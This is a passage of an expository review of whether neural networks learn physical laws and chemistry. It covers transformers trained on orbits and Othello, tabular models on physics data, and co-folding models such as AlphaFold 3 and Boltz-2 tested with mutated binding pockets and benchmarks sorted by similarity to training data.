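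This fits the other evidence better than the idea that the network has no representation of the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer to report whether black or white had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. That answer depends on every square, including those that don't affect the next move. Other researchers have read the board from the internal activity of such networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several studies in which the network first updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the network as having a hidden model of the board and the rules. The probe suggests that the network does not reliably use this representation when it is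 then trained on 100 examples.

### How the Stanford group changed the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and three colleagues at Stanford argued that three features of the original orbit model kept it from learning the true law, and studied the effects of changing them.

The first was the division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These start out random, so bin 3,500 is initially no more similar to its neighbour 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn the layout of space from the data. The Stanford team took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best matched the true coordinate. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The bins span 100 Earth–sun distances, so the typical error was about 11 Earth–sun distances, more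 than the distance from the sun to Saturn. In the fitted coordinates, points on a circle appeared as four blurred clouds.

The team argues that a network with such a poor map cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute the force. This may be part of the explanation, but the network predicted the next position far more accurately than the map would suggest. It must have had better information about location in a form that a weighted sum does not capture, a possibility the team acknowledges.

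In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the team measured how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

By this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, more data eventually brought little improvement, but reducing the number of bins to 128 improved the map greatly.

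Instead of using bins, the network can take the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. The Stanford team identified a likely reason, which is that small errors accumulate when a network builds on its own predictions, and the predicted planet can end up in the sun or fly off to infinity. The team therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, but kept the correct next position as the target, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, this version outperformed the best version with bins for every size of training set.

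Even then, Newton's force did not appear clearly until the team changed the third feature, the length of the context, which is how many past positions the network can use. For short time steps Δt, Newton's law gives the next position r from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the star's pull, so no earlier positions are needed. Fitting an ellipse, however, benefits from seeing as much of the orbit as possible. The team trained networks with different context lengths, then examined them with linear probes, simple models that read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. They looked for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its two axes.

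| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, networks with longer contexts encoded the ellipse more precisely and the force less precisely, and they made better predictions, especially far ahead. According to the team, this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from local positions. Some of the advantage may also come from having more information. Anyone who chose among these networks by long-range accuracy would pick one that fits ellipses over the one with the most precise force.

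The result for two positions comes from an easy setting, in which every orbit had the same central mass (GM = 1), so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network cannot use them to infer how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls. It would need at least one more position, or the star's mass as an input.

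### What a failed transfer shows

Vafa and colleagues tested their networks by fine-tuning them on new tasks. The Stanford team instead used probes to read quantities from its networks. It did not fine-tune the networks to predict forces, so we don't know whether the one with the short context would have passed the fine-tuning test. A probe can also find a quantity that the network does not use.

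Another weakness of fine-tuning is that it changes the network under study. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this can distort the physics in the network's internal representations. The paper's method keeps the network fixed and trains only a simple readout. It recovered F ∝ 1/r² from a model of orbits in a case where methods that alter the network had failed. A network may therefore contain information about the force even when fine-tuning fails to recover it.

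Scores on the inductive bias probe also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 10 examples, it scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. Neither setting gives good scores on both measures, so the overall finding holds, but the scores reflect the fine-tuning procedure as well as the network.

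For many purposes, how a network adapts to new tasks is the right thing to measure. People train general-purpose networks largely to adapt them, and a law that has no influence on new tasks is of little use for that. Across the five types of network, those with better probe scores also tended to do better on new questions about the Othello board. A failed transfer is good evidence about how a network will behave when people adapt it in a similar way, but much weaker evidence about what it computes when it predicts orbits.

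### Whether an ellipse is the wrong mechanism

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu defends the network that fits ellipses as a valid world model. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and different models can do equally well when there is only one task. This seems right for an undisturbed planet, since an ellipse describes its orbit exactly.

Like Kepler's own rules, an ellipse fitted to past positions becomes unreliable when something disturbs the orbit. If a brief push speeds up a planet on a circular orbit by 10%, its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches 53% farther from the star, and the positions from before the push no longer help predict its path. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the two orbits until the old positions had dropped out of its context. A network that calculated the next step from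 the last two positions would predict accurately again almost at once. If the star's mass changed, both networks would go wrong, because they were trained on only one value of GM.

This would be a simple intervention test, but the Stanford team did not run one. They only speculate that a network based on forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations. So far, the only evidence that the short-context network is "Newtonian" comes from the probes.

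Liu also suggests that more varied tasks could push a network towards Newton's laws, because continuing an ellipse works for a single planet but not for chaotic motion, such as that of three stars of similar mass. This seems plausible, so we should be careful with the stronger claim in the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that the law is "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases. The experiments show that a simple restriction was enough for a network to learn the force in one narrow setting, but they don't rule out that varied data could have the same effect.

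### What built-in assumptions contribute

An earlier project did recover Newton's law from orbits, but with much more physics built in. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of data on 31 real bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Its network calculated an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies, equal and opposite for the two members of the pair, as Newton's third law requires. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number representing the body's mass, following Newton's second law, a = F/m. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not favour any direction in space.

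This left the network to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance, and what the masses are. Symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculated the interactions tested over a hundred million formulas. The one with the best score was Newton's:

F = −G m₁m₂ r/r³

The r in the numerator is the vector between the two bodies, so the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance. The network's fitted masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's interaction function with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

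Lemos and colleagues say that the discovery was possible only because of the assumptions they built in. But their data also differed from the simulated orbits that Vafa and colleagues used. In the real solar system, moons and planets pull on each other, so their masses affect the motion of their neighbours. The mass estimates were worst for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The transformer experiment had the same difficulty with the planet's own mass. The two projects therefore had different results because of both their assumptions and their data.

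*Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same approach with networks that learn a Lagrangian, a single function from which the equations of motion follow. In a test on ordinary gravity, the learned potential energy matched the correct 1/r form with an R² of 0.9999 on arrangements of three bodies within the training range. The accelerations calculated from its slope were still off by 2.6% on average, because small ripples in a function affect its slope more than its value.

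The Stanford team's restriction to two positions is a much weaker assumption than any of these. It implies that the next state depends only on the recent past, and leaves out forces, masses and opposite reactions. It also yields less, because although the network's activity contains values that track the force, someone who already knows what a force is has to look for them.

### Physics without units

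Units are another kind of prior knowledge that can narrow the search for a law. Buckingham's theorem states that if a law has n variables and their units involve k independent dimensions, it reduces to a function of n − k dimensionless combinations, apart from a factor that the units fix. Newton's law has four inputs (G, m₁, m₂ and r), and their units involve mass, length and time. That leaves one combination, the ratio of the masses:

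F = (G m₁²/r²) · f(m₂/m₁)

The units alone thus give the inverse square of the distance, and only the function f remains to be found.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks exploit this. Tabular foundation models learn from large numbers of tables to fill in missing entries, and can then do so for a new table without further training. The researchers generated tables from 316 physical equations and compared four such models with six other methods. The foundation models made the best predictions overall, and TabPFN-3 ranked first in almost every condition. The researchers found no sign that the models had seen the equations before.

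However, the models' errors depended on how many columns a table had, and hardly at all on how many dimensionless combinations the inputs could form. The clearest exception was TabPFN-3, whose lead was largest on 26 problems where units alone determine the formula up to a constant. The researchers attributed this to the problems' simple form, since all 26 are power laws. The models receive numbers without units, and none had trained on physical laws, so it would have been surprising if they had used dimensional analysis. The result still shows how well a model can fill in physical data without it.

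The limits were clearest when Tenachi and colleagues gave the models 200 exact measurements of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest. The models reproduced the oscillation within the measured period, but beyond it their predictions flattened out within about half a cycle, close to the level where the weight would eventually settle. They also remained too uncertain on data without noise. With 200 or more measurements, the two TabPFN models gave ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values but contained nearly all of them. A likely reason is that most of these models were trained on artificial tables in which every variable had some random noise, while an exact physical law has none. TabICLv2 was trained on similar tables and had the problem only mildly, so the way the models calculate their ranges may also matter.

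## Altering the binding site: do protein–ligand models respond to chemistry?

A co-folding model predicts where a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. We have no short formula for that position, as we have Newton's law for an orbit, but we can often use chemistry to predict how it should change when the protein is altered. If we remove the parts of the protein that hold the ligand, the ligand should bind less tightly or not at all, so a model that works out positions from chemistry should change its prediction.

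### What holds a molecule in a pocket

Most ligands bind in a pocket, a hollow lined with the side chains of the protein's amino acids. Electric charge holds many of them there. The energy between two charges q₁ and q₂ is proportional to q₁q₂/r, where r is the distance between them, so reversing the sign of one charge turns an attraction into an equally strong repulsion. In a hydrogen bond, which is usually weaker than the attraction between two charges, an oxygen or nitrogen atom on one molecule attracts a hydrogen atom on the other. Shape also matters, because atoms repel each other strongly when they come too close, while a snug fit creates many small attractions.

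ATP, the molecule that powers much of the cell's chemistry, depends heavily on charge to bind to proteins. It has a flat double ring called adenine at one end and a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups at the other. In CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, positively charged side chains hold the tail in place. Glucose has no net charge and binds mainly through hydrogen bonds formed by its five alcohol groups.

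### Spoiling the pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They started with CDK2 and ATP, and picked out the 11 amino acids whose side chains came within 3.5 ångströms of the ligand. They then replaced all 11 at once, in three different ways:

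- **Glycine.** Its side chain is a single hydrogen atom, so this removes the side chains' charges and hydrogen bonds and leaves empty space.
- **Phenylalanine.** Its side chain is a bulky, water-repelling ring, so 11 of them should fill the pocket.
- **Dissimilar amino acids.** Each replacement differs sharply from the original in size and polarity. For example, a positively charged lysine becomes glycine, and a water-repelling leucine becomes a negatively charged aspartate.

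For the third change, the team measured how different two amino acids are with the Miyata distance:

d = √[(Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²]

Here Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between the two amino acids, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences.

The team ran physics simulations of each altered protein to estimate how ATP would actually behave. The method, funnel metadynamics, adds a bias that makes ATP leave and re-enter the pocket often enough to estimate how much of the time it would spend there.

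| CDK2 pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All four in the right place, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold) |
| All glycine | 42% | All four in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 fully inside the pocket; the other two moved it, but not far |
| Dissimilar | 0% | All four in the original pocket |

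The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks. ATP still has contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so a model that leaves it in the pocket may be right. The other two results are harder to defend. Several of those predictions contained overlapping atoms, which no real structure could have. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 did stack the adenine ring against one of the new tryptophans, which is a favourable contact, but according to the simulations, ATP should not have been in that pocket.

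All four models had been trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, with an inhibitor whose structure was not in any of the training sets. RoseTTAFold misplaced the inhibitor even without mutations. The other three models placed it correctly, and predicted almost the same position after each of the three changes to the pocket. They could not have reproduced that exact structure from their training data, but they could still have relied on related ones, because the inhibitor sits in the ATP pocket, which MEK1 shares with CDK2 and other enzymes in the kinase family.

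To test more than two or three proteins, Masters and colleagues also altered the pockets of 285 complexes from a standard collection, using only AlphaFold 3. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligand positions that had been correct (within 2 ångströms) stayed the same. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% placed the ligand in its original position when the pocket was intact, and between 42% and 52% did so after the mutations, a reduction of between a third and nearly a half. AlphaFold 3 does respond to the pocket, but its predictions change much less often than the chemistry would suggest. The team found no link between which predictions changed and the protein family, the number of training examples or the properties of the pocket.

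The models' input may partly explain this. Most of them look up related sequences and structures before making a prediction. Changing a dozen amino acids out of several hundred hardly affects this search, so much of the input stays the same. This can't be the full explanation, though. As the team told its reviewers, Chai-1 has the same problem without using information from alignments of related sequences.

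### Changing the ligand

The team also changed the ligand while keeping the protein the same. They started with glucose bound to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase and added methyl groups to the sugar's hydroxyl groups one at a time. Each methyl group replaces a hydrogen that could form a hydrogen bond, and it takes up more room.

Chai-1 most clearly responded as the team expected, moving the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group and keeping it out from then on. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved the sugar out but left it nearby. Boltz-1 still placed the fully methylated sugar close to its original position.

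The simulations make Chai-1's result look a little less impressive. In them, glucose was bound 91% of the time when unmodified, 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two, and 0% with three or more. Chai-1 therefore correctly moved the heavily modified sugars out of the binding site, but it probably should have left the sugar with one methyl group in place. AlphaFold 3 correctly left that sugar in place, but it also left some of the later ones that should have moved. None of the four models matched the simulations across the whole series, though one series of sugars is too little to rank them.

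For the last test, the team replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges. The pocket had attracted the negative tail, so it should repel these groups. With one positive charge, all four models left the ligand almost where it had been. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly moved it. The model that did best on the sugar test was among the worst on this one, so it is difficult to say that any one model has learned the relevant chemistry in general.

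In the simulations, these altered molecules were never in ATP's original position. However, a ligand counted as bound only if it was within 2 ångströms of that position, including its charged groups. A ligand whose tail swung away while its adenine stayed in place would not have counted, so the result is stronger evidence against the predicted position of the tail than against that of the adenine.

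### Objections to the tests

Most of the serious objections are in the published *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies. One reviewer found the results unsurprising because AlphaFold 3 and similar models are meant for pairs that are known to bind. Training on measured complexes gives a model no examples of a ligand that fails to bind, and the model always outputs a position for the ligand.

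This explains the failures well, but it doesn't make them harmless. A co-folding model can place a ligand anywhere on the protein's surface, so it can move the ligand away from a blocked or repellent pocket or give the prediction a low confidence score. Another reviewer pointed out that confidence fell from above 90 to below 90 when the team altered CDK2 and its ligands, and argued that only predictions above 90 should count. The team replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unaltered complexes reached that level, even though about 80% of the predictions were correct. Users who applied this cut-off would have to discard most of the correct predictions.

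Confidence scores are more useful in some natural cases. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) compared predictions from a version of Boltz-1 with measured structures of cell-surface receptors. The model often placed ligands in the receptor's usual pocket when they bind elsewhere, but its confidence in the protein–ligand contact was consistently below 0.80 for these predictions. When the score was above 0.95, the predicted position was correct more than 75% of the time.

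A more basic difficulty is that nobody has tested experimentally whether the ligands bind to the altered proteins. The team concedes this in the *Peer Review File*, and it ran the long simulations for only a few systems. Faster physics-based methods did not resolve the question. One estimated that the ligand would bind more strongly to the pocket full of phenylalanine than to the original (−236 against −194 kilojoules per mole). A docking program also put the ligand back within 2.3 ångströms of its original position in that pocket, although its task was easy because a co-folding model had already built the structure around the ligand. Still, these results show that physics-based methods can fail such a test too.

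The altered proteins might not even fold. At a reviewer's request, the team used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of the 285 altered proteins without their ligands. In 95% of cases, the predicted backbone was within 1.5 ångströms of the expected shape. But this check assumes that AlphaFold 3's prediction would change if a protein no longer folded, and later work suggests that it often would not. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made deliberately disruptive mutations in 200 proteins. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins. Its predictions also changed very little for 15 proteins that can switch between two folds, even when the mutations targeted positions that trigger the switch in experiments. Predictions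 from ESMFold, which uses a protein language model instead of an alignment, changed much more, but the study did not establish whether those changes were correct.

The pocket tests therefore don't measure how often the models would be wrong about proteins that exist. They can still show what a prediction depends on, because this only requires comparing two outputs of the same model. If a ligand's predicted position stays the same when its charged partners are removed, the model did not need those partners to predict it, whatever the real protein would do. The model may still use charge, since several cues may each be enough to produce the same answer. Overlapping atoms are also an error whether or not the protein would fold.

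The University of Basel's public statement on the study, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), goes further. In it, Lill says that even the most advanced models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before". The word "only" is hard to reconcile with Chai-1's handling of the sugar, or with two models' partial removal of the positively charged ligands. The statement also attributes the "more than half" result to the models in general, but the team ran the large test on AlphaFold 3 alone.

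### Tests of Boltz-2

Among the newer models, researchers have tested Boltz-2 the most in this way. *Boltz-2* (2025) describes the model's main addition as predicting affinity, or how tightly a ligand binds. This removes one objection to the earlier tests, because the model can predict that a ligand binds weakly.

Adury, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, used Boltz-2 to rank molecules by predicted binding to two drug targets, JAK2 and the alpha-2A receptor. They then disrupted the binding pockets by replacing the key amino acids with alanine, phenylalanine, or amino acids of opposite charge or polarity. If the ranking depended on the fit between ligand and pocket, the molecules that bind to the normal protein should no longer have ranked highest.

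With the altered pockets, true binders still ranked higher than chance would predict, though less clearly. Adury and colleagues divided the share of true binders in the top 30% of the ranking by their share in the whole set, so a ratio of 1 means no better than chance. For JAK2, the ratio was about 3.2 with the normal pocket and between 1.5 and 2.5 with the altered ones. For the alpha-2A receptor, it fell from 2.0–2.5 to 1.3–2.0. Much of the ranking must therefore come from the molecules themselves, perhaps because they resemble known drugs. The drop in performance suggests that the pocket also contributed, although Adury and colleagues treat the results as proof of memorisation. They were promoting a rival method based on physics, and did not run it on the altered pockets.

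Bret, Sindt and Rognan found something similar with a different set of molecules. Boltz-2 separated active compounds from inactive ones very well, but its classifications did not respond to mutations at key positions in the binding site. In some cases, they hardly changed even when the researchers substituted a different protein.

Tests on real mutations give more favourable results. Suenaga and Okimoto (2026), in *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns*, tested Boltz-2 on mutations found in cancer patients, many of which make tumours resistant to a drug. Laboratories have measured how much more of each drug it takes to block the mutated enzyme. Boltz-2's predicted changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured ones but were too small. For example, a single mutation in the enzyme ABL1 makes the drug dasatinib about 2,100 times less potent, but Boltz-2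 predicted a factor of about 63. For ponatinib, which still works against this mutation, the measured factor was 5 and the predicted one about 3.

These results seem to conflict with the insensitivity that the other two groups found. One possible reason is that Boltz-2 had already learned from data on these drugs. Many of the measurements had been public for years before its release in databases that supplied its training data, and Suenaga and Okimoto could not rule out that it had trained on some of them. The model may also handle single, realistic mutations better than a completely rebuilt pocket. Measuring drugs against new mutations absent from the databases would help distinguish between these explanations.

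The evidence on shape is less encouraging. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in protein shape. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 were about equally accurate, and both did poorly, particularly on single mutations with large effects.

### A missing phosphate and a second drug

Changing the ligand can also be a natural test whose answer experiments have already established. The bacterial protein EF-Tu helps deliver amino acids to the ribosome, where the cell builds proteins. It is compact when it holds the molecule GTP and opens up when it holds GDP, which has one fewer phosphate group. Hasyim used this and other cases to study Boltz-2 in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026).

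Boltz-2 placed the protein's parts within about 1 ångström of the measured structure when the protein was bound to a close relative of GTP. It still predicted the compact form with GDP, which put one part of the protein 36.5 ångströms from its correct position. Removing the phosphate correctly loosened a small region near the binding site, but the protein almost never opened. AlphaFold 3 made the same kind of error with cereblon, predicting the closed shape with or without the drug. Memorisation alone doesn't explain Boltz-2's error, because the training data included the open structure with GDP.

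Boltz-2 did much better on p38α, an enzyme with two pockets that can each bind the ligand 4-FPP. With 4-FPP alone, the model put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a drug that binds in the main pocket, the model put the drug there and 4-FPP in the other pocket 99.99% of the time. This is the correct response to a real change in the chemistry, but the training data contained structures with these arrangements, so the model may have reproduced them.

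The MEK1 inhibitor from the earlier tests is no longer an unseen case either, because its structure was public before the cut-off date for Boltz-2's training data. Hasyim judges that Boltz-2 probably memorised it.

### Why the models struggle

The training data are an obvious possible cause, since they contain so few examples of failure to bind. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) instead examines whether the network's design and training objective contribute to the problem. It treats Boltz-1 as an interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of atoms from their positions. Physicists already train networks for this task, and the forces on the atoms can be calculated from how the energy changes as they move. Boltz-1 was poor at learning energies.

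The paper traces the problem to the way Boltz-1 handles distance. Like other transformers, the network uses attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences every other part. For parts i and j, the weight is proportional to

exp(sᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ measures how well the two parts' features match, and bᵢⱼ is a "pair bias", an extra term for that particular pair. Information about the distance between two atoms enters through the pair bias. Electrical attraction changes with distance, and the repulsion between overlapping atoms changes very sharply, so a network needs this information in a usable form. Boltz-1 encodes it in a way that does not support learning energies. A revised encoding and other simple changes to the design improved the results significantly.

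This is good evidence that the architecture is one obstacle, but it does not show that changing it would be enough, because an interatomic potential is trained on energies, while a co-folding model is trained mainly on finished structures. A network that can represent repulsion may still learn to find the usual pocket if that is enough to fit the structures. Running the pocket tests on the revised model would check this directly.

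A third possibility is that the models have learned the correct binding positions but rarely produce them. *Boltz-Perturb* (2026) argues this for Boltz-2. Its researchers fed the true coordinates into the model and found that it already encoded correct positions that its ordinary predictions missed. To reach more of these positions, they add noise to the signals that guide a prediction.

Hasyim's work on EF-Tu supports part of this argument. The sampling method was designed to find rare structures while tracking the probability the model assigns them, and it found the correct open form with GDP. But Boltz-2 assigned a probability of only 0.0009% to structures anywhere near that form. Better sampling can find such a structure, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to choose it over the compact form.

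## Proteins and ligands unlike the training data

The pocket tests used altered proteins that may never have existed. Researchers can also test co-folding models on real complexes measured after the models' training-data cutoff, sorted by their similarity to the training data. Because the chemistry of binding is the same for familiar and unfamiliar complexes, a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both, unless the unfamiliar ones are harder for some other reason.

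### New complexes and their nearest relatives

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a test of this kind called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model called Protenix. The team compared each complex with the earlier ones in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and scored the resemblance as

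similarity = pocket coverage × SuCOS

Pocket coverage is the share of the new pocket that also appears in the older complex. SuCOS measures how well the two ligands overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. The product of pocket coverage and SuCOS, on a scale from 0 to 100, is high only if a similar ligand sits in a similar position in a similar pocket.

A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its measured position and its distances to the surrounding protein were accurate. For all four models, the success rate was lower for complexes less similar to the training data. The trend was the same when the team used only the 2-ångström criterion, and when it kept only one complex from each group of close relatives.

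To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the team ran a docking program, which tries out positions for a ligand in a fixed protein structure and scores them with approximate physics. Given the protein's measured shape and the pocket's location, docking did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, which is good evidence that the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. It doesn't show that docking is the better method, because nobody knows the protein's exact bound shape before measuring the complex. When the team docked ligands into the pockets that AlphaFold 3 had predicted, success again depended on similarity. The models usually found the right pocket and roughly the right arrangement of amino acids around it, but small errors in a pocket's shape can keep a ligand out.

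The team also tried copying the most similar training complex, laying the new ligand over the old one and making small adjustments to remove clashes. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate by the 2-ångström criterion. The method had an unfair advantage, because the team used the correct answer to choose which complex to copy. But the result shows that scoring well on familiar complexes requires little more than recalling similar ones.

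Most benchmarks consist largely of complexes similar to the training data. In the PoseBusters set, on which AlphaFold 3 outscored the older docking programs, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50. Even new structures are mostly close to old ones. In the version of Škrinjar and colleagues' *Runs N' Poses* dataset that excludes the most common ligands, only 76 of 2,073 complexes have a similarity below 20.

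Physical plausibility changed little with similarity to the training data. Among the correct predictions, about 67% passed all the PoseBusters checks when the similarity was below 50, and about 72% did when it was above. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that uses physics-inspired terms to steer its predictions, fixed most of the implausible structures but placed no more ligands correctly. A user therefore can't tell from a prediction's plausible geometry whether the protein and ligand resemble the training data.

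Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models "largely memorize" ligand positions. The results fit at least as well with a slightly weaker claim, that the models place ligands by analogy with training examples. Some predictions were correct even in the group with the lowest similarity, many of them for cofactors (helper molecules that many enzymes use) and relatives of amino acids and nucleotides. These molecules appear in many different pockets in the training data, so the models may have learned something more general about them than about typical drugs, which usually appear in only a few. More data of the usual kind helped less. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional entries from the Protein Data Bank, which made more of the test complexes familiar, but it did no better than Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity.

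Reviewers of the team's 2025 preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, pointed out that AlphaFold 3's developers had used structures from after the cutoff to choose between versions of the model. Some of those structures may be in the benchmark. This could have raised AlphaFold 3's scores a little but would not explain why all four models did worse on unfamiliar complexes. The reviewers also thought that the team had accepted structures of rather low quality. But if poor structures had caused the trend, docking should also have done worse on the unfamiliar complexes.

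### A training set that overlaps with the test

Similar problems affect programs that predict a ligand's affinity from the structure of the protein-ligand complex. Developers usually train these programs on a database called PDBbind and test them on a benchmark called CASF. As *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* explains, CASF's main test set comes from PDBbind. Developers remove the test complexes before training, but close relatives of those complexes remain in the training data.

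In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between training and test complexes. They counted a pair as too similar if the proteins had nearly the same shape, the ligands were similar in structure and position, and the affinities differed by less than a factor of ten. They found nearly 600 such pairs, involving 49% of the test complexes.

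They then predicted affinities without any model of binding. For each of the 285 complexes in the 2016 version of CASF, they found the five most similar training complexes and averaged their affinities. The correlation with the measured values was 0.716, competitive with some published neural networks. When they chose the training complexes by ligand similarity alone, the correlation was 0.707.

To make the test fairer, the team removed the training complexes that resembled test complexes, along with many that nearly duplicated each other, and called the cleaned set CleanSplit. The team retrained two existing networks, Pafnucy and GenScore, and its own new network, GEMS. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a prediction is off by a factor of ten.

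| Method | Error, original training data | Error, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Average of the five with the most similar ligands | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. GenScore lost much less accuracy and ended at 1.36, so high scores on the original benchmark depended on the overlap to different degrees.

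On the 144 test complexes that never had close relatives in the training data, GEMS had an error of 1.48 after training on the full set and 1.37 after training on the smaller, cleaned set. This result supports the suggestion by Graber and colleagues that large groups of near-duplicates encourage a network to match structures instead of learning what determines affinity.

Graber and colleagues' claim that GEMS has a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions goes further than the evidence. It rests on the last row of the table, where removing the protein makes the predictions worse. This shows that GEMS uses information about the protein, but not how. Even with the cleaned data, the version given only ligands was not far behind Pafnucy, which was given both ligands and proteins. The team also revised the design of GEMS after early versions did poorly on the benchmark with cleaned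 data, so the benchmark may have influenced their choices.

### Hundreds of new ligands for one viral protein

The most favourable recent evidence for co-folding models comes from Mac1, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein and a target for antiviral drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compares co-folding models with a docking program, DOCK3.7, using measured structures that had not yet been published. The team had measured 551 ligands bound to Mac1, and 489 of the structures were clear enough to use. The co-folding models received the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula, while DOCK3.7 received a measured structure of the protein bound to an early inhibitor.

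AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for DOCK3.7. Co-folding has also done well against docking in other studies. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* tested several methods on ligands from drug companies and scored the contacts between ligand and protein from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80 and the docking program AutoDock Vina 0.38, though these runs were not blind. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also found that co-folding generally did better than docking but had difficulty with new binding positions.

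On Mac1, AlphaFold 3's errors showed no meaningful relationship to the similarity between a ligand and its closest match in the training data. It placed some quite dissimilar molecules within 1 ångström. This does not necessarily contradict the results from Runs N' Poses, because Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how the ligands sit in their pockets. Two molecules with quite different chemical structures can put similar chemical groups in the same places, and Škrinjar and colleagues found that comparing chemical structures misses many such cases.

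Up to 326 of the lab's earlier ligands for Mac1 were also in public databases before the models' training cutoffs, and most of the new ligands belonged to four structural groups. AlphaFold 3 could have learned from the earlier complexes which chemical groups belong where in the Mac1 pocket, and applied that to new molecules. This generalisation is useful, since drug developers often make hundreds of variants of a molecule for one protein, but it is narrower than learning how molecules bind in general. Scoring the Mac1 ligands with the measure from Runs N' Poses would show how many were unlike the training data.

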